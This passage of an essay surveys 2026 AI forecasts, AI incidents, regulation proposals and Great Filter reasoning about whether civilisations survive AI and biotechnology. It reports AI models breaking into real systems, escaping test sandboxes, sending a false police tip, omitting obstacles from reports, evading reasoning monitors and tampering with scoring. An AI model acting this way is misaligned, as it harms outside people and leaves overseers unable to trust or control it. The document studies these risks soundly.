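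In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, so a year's progress now takes about seven months. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 per cent. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers.

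They tried several methods of predicting the date:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Their main model, adjusted to fit a speed-up of 1.7 times | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

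They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

Most of these methods rely on data from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Outsiders therefore can't check the figure that the forecast depends on most. Lifland and colleagues say that they wrote quickly, may have made mistakes and do not know why their earlier model was wrong.

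Still, others have expressed similar views. Anthropic has told investors that it may "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is AI doubling the rate of progress compared with the fastest earlier sustained rate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

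If Lifland and colleagues are right, people may have only a year or two to learn from weak AI systems before they face very strong ones. The forecast is mainly about AI's capabilities and much less about its goals.

### What AI has done without permission

The best evidence about AI behaviour comes from companies' own incident reports. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. The models were instructed to attack fictional targets and were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet.

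Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then searched 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as bad. The company also concluded that the models tended to dismiss signs that the systems they were dealing with were real, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* emphasises instead that no model had decided to break out, because the testers had left the connection open.

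That explanation does not cover an incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its staff had deliberately given the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 attempts, in ways that affected real people and organisations. OpenAI has also disclosed that its models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from a sealed test environment.

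In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further cases, in which Claude had run commands on somebody else's server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that was meant to require payment or a password, and got around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and the cases were much less serious than those of the summer.

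Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, used a web form to send Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, though the page gave no description. The police system marked the message as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

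OpenAI's findings about GPT-6.2 Astra are more about honesty than hacking. Mowshowitz reports that the model did about as well as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's behaviour tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work, such as a missing file it needed. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading programs that check its written reasoning for trouble.

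### How far this is from seizing control

As far as anyone has reported, none of these models tried to take over anything. The incidents look even less like a takeover when compared with the four things RAND's researchers thought an AI would need in order to kill everyone.

| What an AI would need | What companies and testers reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The goal of causing extinction | No sign of it; the models were trying to finish narrow tasks |
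| Control over important physical systems | Access to some companies' computers, but not to weapons or factories |
| The ability to persuade people and avoid detection | A false tip that went to spam, and some success at evading monitors in tests |
| The ability to keep running without people | No sign of it |

Some researchers think the incidents matter anyway because of what caused them. MIRI argues that training may give an AI goals that were merely correlated with high scores. Anthropic tested a version of this idea by deliberately training a model on 80 tasks where cheating was possible (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic, 2026). In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own scoring, tried to get around monitoring and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The original model and several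 publicly available ones did not behave nearly as badly in the same simulations.

This is good evidence that flawed training can produce a general tendency to do harm for a higher score. It also slightly supports MIRI's view, since nobody had asked for that tendency. But the model's behaviour was directed at high scores, not power, and Anthropic could produce or largely avoid it by changing the training. Barnett and colleagues expected this kind of failure, which people notice and correct while it is still easy to fix.

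It is less clear how long people can go on noticing. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them. When it paused to check, it flagged more than one in ten for problems. Mowshowitz argues that if a model recognises tests more often and its scores stay the same, its developers are losing ground. If a model usually recognises tests, they can't show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching.

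Anthropic gives a more practical reason to study small failures. Once researchers catch an AI altering records or hiding a change, they can measure how often similar things happen and build safeguards. The incidents of 2026 are fairly strong evidence that developers can't yet reliably keep a capable AI within its limits, though they do little to show that an AI will try to take over.

### Attempts to slow down

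On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Anthropic wrote that some of its senior leaders had signed, and that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace as soon as possible.

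In November, Amodei, whose January essay warned of the dangers, set out a plan for legislation. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Critics have attacked the plan and its author from opposite sides. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to suit themselves. Anthropic could afford to comply with such rules more easily than a small competitor, but the waiting period would first affect whichever company had the strongest models, and Anthropic is among the leaders. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, with more than 1,000 signatures, instead called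 Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. In February the company had dropped its commitment to pause on its own if necessary.

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. On their forecast, Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days looks short. METR's time horizon doubles in about 110 days, so the wait would be less than one doubling. Gan's models suggest the delay would help only if researchers used it to make the next system safer.

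The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Several companies signed these commitments, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to apply.

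Since 2 August, EU law has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the incidents in which their models attacked outside systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, so it might not cover tests of unreleased models. The most powerful AI may well be unreleased, because companies use new models internally before they sell them.

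Companies have also restrained themselves for short periods. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training after it saw signs of cheating, and in April it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month. After the summer incidents it paused some tests and its riskier training, and in October it cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could show that its monitoring worked. These pauses were real restraint because they took money and time, but most ended within weeks, and all were responses to something that had already gone wrong.

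Biologists did better with mirror life, stopping before anyone had made a mirror cell, but few people were working on it and hardly anyone stood to profit. AI is much harder to give up because it is already useful and every developer fears falling behind. Governments and companies have shown that they can find, admit and repair failures, but not yet that they can hold back a profitable technology before it does serious harm. None of the measures in force in December 2026 requires a company to wait before it uses a stronger AI to build the next one.

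## Would nearly every civilisation fail?

Humanity might still lose control of AI or biotechnology, but such failures would help explain why we see no other civilisations only if almost all of them had failed too. In *Don't fear the Filter*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) argued that global warming doesn't meet this standard. He thought it might destroy 100 million civilisations in every billion, or even 900 million, but not 999,999,999. If warming were the only obstacle, the few that cut their emissions in time would have reached the stars, and we would have met them. Alexander thought hostile AI might in theory destroy enough civilisations, but he found it hard to believe that almost every advanced civilisation would fall to it.

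### How few could escape

Garrett's optimistic figures allow a more exact version of this argument, though neither he nor Alexander did the calculation. They imply about 100 million civilisations over the galaxy's history. If each has a chance p of expanding, the chance that none does is:

(1 − p)^100,000,000

For this to be one half, p must be about 7 in a billion. Suppose also that a civilisation needs 200 years to settle other stars and faces the same hazard rate, h, in each of those years. Then (1 − h)^200 must be about 7 in a billion, so h is about 9 per cent a year.

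The table gives the hazard rate for other settlement times. The last column assumes that a million galaxies like ours are all empty.

| Years needed to settle other stars | Yearly risk that would probably empty one galaxy | Yearly risk that would probably empty a million galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31% | 48% |
| 200 | 9% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.19% | 0.33% |

Ord's one-in-six risk per century is about 0.18 per cent a year. That is only a fiftieth of the risk a 200-year window requires, but it would almost be enough if settlement took 10,000 years. A late filter is therefore much more plausible if interstellar travel is slow to develop and the danger persists. If the danger passed after a few centuries, as believers in a time of perils expect, tens of millions of civilisations would survive at Ord's level of risk.

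A technology could also be a small part of the filter. In the version of Hanson's argument with eleven hard steps, one step is avoiding self-destruction, and one civilisation in a hundred manages it. Self-destruction then makes expanding civilisations a hundred times rarer, while the other ten steps make them rarer by a factor of 10^20, so the sky would look just as empty if no civilisation destroyed itself.

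The standard is so strict that raising the estimate of a risk can make that risk less likely to be the filter. *The Great Filter isn’t magic either* gives a hypothetical example in which we put the overall risk of nuclear war at 10 per cent. If an excellent study raised this to 20 per cent, we could be more confident that the true figure was nowhere near 99.99 per cent. If another study lowered it to 5 per cent by showing that earlier work had missed important facts, we would have to wonder what else researchers had missed. The essay concludes that people who fear a late filter should worry most about poorly understood risks, such as biotechnology, and much less about well-measured ones, such as asteroids.

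### When civilisations differ

Sotos calculated that at a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, only one civilisation in a trillion trillion would last 56,000 years. This assumes that all civilisations have the same hazard rate. Suppose instead that their rates vary around the same average and follow an exponential distribution, in which low rates are common and very high ones are rare. A civilisation with hazard rate r has a chance of about e^(−rt) of lasting t years. Averaging this over all the rates gives:

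average survival = 1 / (1 + mean rate × t)

With a mean rate of 0.001 and 56,000 years, the result is 1 in 57.

Sotos did not do this calculation, but the formula is well established. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* uses it to explain how people should value a future reward when they are unsure how likely they are to lose it.

Variation in hazard rates raises average survival because a lower rate improves the safer civilisations' chances far more than a higher rate reduces the others'. Suppose half of all civilisations have an annual hazard rate of 1.9 in 1,000 and the other half 0.1 in 1,000, so that the average is still 1 in 1,000. After 56,000 years, practically none of the more dangerous half remain, but practically none would have survived at the average rate either. About 1 in 270 of the safer half remain, or 1 in 540 of the original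 total.

The amount of variation matters a great deal. These figures use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that includes the exponential.

| Standard deviation of hazard rates, with a mean of 1 in 1,000 | Civilisations still going after 56,000 years |
|---|---|
| Zero | 1 in a trillion trillion |
| A tenth of the mean | 1 in 20 billion billion |
| About a third of the mean | 1 in 160 million |
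| Equal to the mean (the exponential case) | 1 in 57 |

Sotos says that letting P vary would shorten a civilisation's life. This is true if P varies between actors within one civilisation, because a single person who is certain to attack ends it at once, however harmless everyone else is. The effect is reversed if P varies between civilisations, because one civilisation's disaster does not end the others.

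The exponential case makes survival relatively likely because it gives some civilisations almost no risk. Suppose instead that no civilisation can get its hazard rate below 1 in 2,000, and that the excess over this minimum follows an exponential distribution, with the overall mean still 1 in 1,000. Only about one civilisation in 40 trillion would then last 56,000 years. A late filter therefore depends much more on the lowest risk civilisations can reach than on the average risk.

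Nobody knows how the lifetimes of civilisations vary. *Contact Inequality* (2020) assumes that all civilisations face the same constant risk of ending each year. It reports that this assumption fits the lifetimes of past life on Earth reasonably well, and also those of past human civilisations, which lasted 336 years on average. That is some evidence against very wide variation, but those civilisations all belonged to one species, and none could have wiped it out.

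*Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) also considers hazard rates that fall with time, which would produce a small number of very long-lived civilisations. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) applies a pattern seen in human technology, in which the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The formula above follows the same pattern over long periods. Half of all civilisations end within 1,000 years, but after that each tenfold drop in the number of survivors takes roughly ten times as long as the one before. Even if most civilisations died young, there would still be far too many old ones for the late-filter explanation to work.

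### Do all civilisations share one fate?

The assumption of a common fate also affects what we should expect for ourselves. The traditional doomsday argument assumes that you are a randomly chosen human. If humanity will eventually include a million times as many people as have lived so far, you are among the first millionth of all humans. On this assumption, that would be so unlikely that someone who began with even odds of such a future should lower its probability to about one in a million.

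In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) apply the same reasoning to a universe with many civilisations, some short-lived and some long-lived. They first treat every possible share of long-lived civilisations, from none to all, as equally likely. Our early position then makes low shares more probable, but humanity's chance of a long future falls only from 50 to 7 per cent. They get back to one in a million only by assuming that either all civilisations are long-lived or none are.

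By their formula, there is only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that fewer than 7 in a billion civilisations survive, before we take into account that we have detected no others. But the result is sensitive to the starting assumptions. If civilisations face five independent threats and we know equally little about each, humanity's chance of survival falls to about 1 in 5,000. And someone who starts with a one-in-a-million chance that only a billionth of civilisations survive could end up giving humanity no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of survival.

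### What could make failure uniform

Competition might keep every civilisation's risk high. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, argues that competitive pressure can lead a society to an outcome that almost nobody would have chosen, and gives the rise of agriculture as an example. Rival states might adopt dangerous AI under the same pressure. Evolution probably produces competitors on other planets too, so this pressure could be very widespread. But Assadi says that a world government, strong cooperation between states, or a strong advantage for defenders could in principle stop it. A late filter requires almost every civilisation to lack all three. If only one in a thousand had one of them in time and went on to expand, Garrett's figures would give 100,000 expanding civilisations.

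A world government might not be an escape, though. Overcoming Bias' *Our Likely Future Filter*, a later essay by Hanson, argues that the biggest obstacle still ahead is a stable government that stops anyone from leaving. Hanson had earlier been about equally worried about disasters caused by too little coordination. He now points to the long growth of state power and the merging of the world's cultures, trends he expects to continue even if one civilisation falls and another replaces it. Civilisations might then either destroy themselves because they failed to coordinate, or coordinate and lock themselves in. This makes near-universal silence more plausible, but AI and disease would cause only some of it. One reader replied that such a government seems unlikely to last half a billion years.

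Technologies could also arrive in much the same order everywhere. Sotos and Garrett both expect settlement to come last. That seems reasonable, but it only creates a dangerous interval, and the shorter the interval, the higher the yearly risk has to be for nearly every civilisation to fail. If self-sustaining settlements usually came 50 years after superintelligence and settlers could then quickly move on to other stars, AI would have to carry a yearly risk of about 31 per cent on practically every planet.

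Sotos describes a danger of that size. If a thousand actors each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of ending civilisation, fewer than one civilisation in a billion would last 25 years. One attack is enough in his model, so it would hardly matter that most of the actors were peaceful. Cautious and reckless individuals average out in a large population, which makes civilisations more alike but does not remove differences between species. With the same number of capable actors, a species whose members were on average a thousand times less likely to attack would last a thousand times as long. Sotos accepts that nobody can work out the psychology of aliens from first principles.

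A better argument for uniform failure is that danger might keep growing. In Sotos's model, if the number of capable actors, E, grows by 1 per cent a year, a civilisation that starts with a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 a year has a median lifetime of about 210 years. One that starts out a hundred times safer has a median of about 650 years, only a few centuries more, whereas its median would be 69,000 years if E stayed constant. However, E can't exceed the population. At 1 per cent a year, it would grow from a thousand people to ten billion in about 1,600 years, and its growth would then have to slow. A civilisation could also stop the growth earlier by restricting access.

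### Differences in biology, politics and caution

Species that catch few diseases from each other, perhaps because they live alone or in small groups, would be harder to wipe out with a pathogen. Some planets might have had a single government since long before they had computers. Some long-lived species might plan centuries ahead and wait for proof that a machine is safe. These possibilities are speculative, but a late filter requires that neither they nor any other form of unusual caution occur in any of about 100 million civilisations.

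Knowing about the danger probably wouldn't set humanity apart from the civilisations that failed. Carl Shulman, quoted on the EA Forum, argues that if there is a late filter, our adopting a safety strategy is strong evidence that it will not work, because many earlier civilisations presumably tried it too. Only a very rare strategy could offer much hope. This follows if we already know that nearly every civilisation fails, but *The Great Filter isn’t magic either* points out that improbable success is also evidence against a late filter. If humanity managed something that seemed extremely hard, such as persuading its most powerful leaders to take the danger seriously, we should become less confident that such a filter exists.

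Several partial obstacles might together stop nearly every civilisation, even if no single one could. Ivliev suggests that civilisations rarely combine long-term stability, control over AI, autonomous industry and the ability to extend that industry beyond the home planet. If these were four independent tests, about a 1 in 110 chance of passing each would give Garrett's galaxy an even chance of being empty. That is much easier to believe than a single test that only 7 in a billion pass. But the tests are probably related. A society stable enough to last for thousands of years may also be better at controlling its machines, and autonomous industry would make it much easier to expand. If passing one test makes a civilisation likelier to pass the others, more civilisations would pass all four than if the tests were independent.

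### Collapse and further attempts

A civilisation that collapses may also recover. Blanco and colleagues simulated ten imagined futures for humanity, running each one 200 times. Societies in these simulations can collapse and recover. Technology advances by a fixed amount each year, and a collapse destroys part of it. The futures differ in how people govern themselves, how fast they use resources and how often disasters strike.

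| Future | Average number of collapses in 1,000 years | Share of the time it is active |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Age, a stable and equal society with plentiful resources | 0 | 100% |
| Ouroboros, a society that goes through cycles of collapse and regrowth | About 2 | 87% |
| Restoration, a society rebuilding after an earlier collapse | About 7.5 | 57% |
| Living with the Land, a low-impact society with scarce resources | About 6.6 | 38% |

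Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. The civilisation's fate usually depended most on how quickly it used resources and how much it recovered after a collapse. The exception was Sword of Damocles, an advanced but risky society in which random disasters mattered most.

Seven of the ten futures always collapse, but we cannot infer from this how many real civilisations would fail, because Blanco and colleagues chose the settings to fit each story, not to match observations. They made every collapse recoverable, and they gave the two futures that never collapse no disasters and no loss of resources. The results do show that frequent collapse can fall far short of a late filter. Sword of Damocles has the highest disaster rate of the ten, at 1 in 200 a year, but it still has a 37 per cent chance of going 200 years without a disaster. On the assumption used earlier, that would be long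 enough to settle other stars.

If survivors always rebuilt within 10,000 years, a planet could have about 100,000 attempts in a billion years. The yearly risk during a 200-year window would then have to be about 14 per cent, instead of 9, for Garrett's galaxy to have an even chance of being empty. That increase is small, but the calculation assumes that every attempt is equally dangerous. If each new society had different politics and a different attitude to risk, it would be much more likely that at least one was safe enough to succeed.

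### Whether other planets offer protection

Settling other planets would prevent one disaster from ending everything, provided the settlements could survive without supplies from home. Sotos recommends treating each planet as a separate civilisation with its own E and P. Suppose ten self-sufficient planets each have a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 a year. The chance that at least one lasts a thousand years is 99 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for a single planet. Sotos adds that P might change for a civilisation that sees a neighbouring one destroy itself, but he does not say whether it would rise or fall.

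Distance protects well against disease. A journey to Mars takes more than six months, so most infections would cause symptoms before the ship arrived, and settlers could turn it away. A pathogen that stayed hidden for years might still get through. Instructions for making a pathogen could also get through, because a radio message reaches Mars in minutes and every settlement would have its own biologists. A single attacker would probably destroy only one planet, but a movement with followers on several planets could attack them all. Even a coordinated attack would be difficult between stars, because a message to the nearest star takes more than four years and a ship would probably take decades or centuries.

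AI could cross these distances more easily than a germ could, because software can travel by radio. Settlers on a planet without breathable air would also depend on computers to stay alive. Nearby settlements would therefore offer little protection against a superintelligence trying to kill everyone, and distant ones would help only if the machines could not or did not follow.
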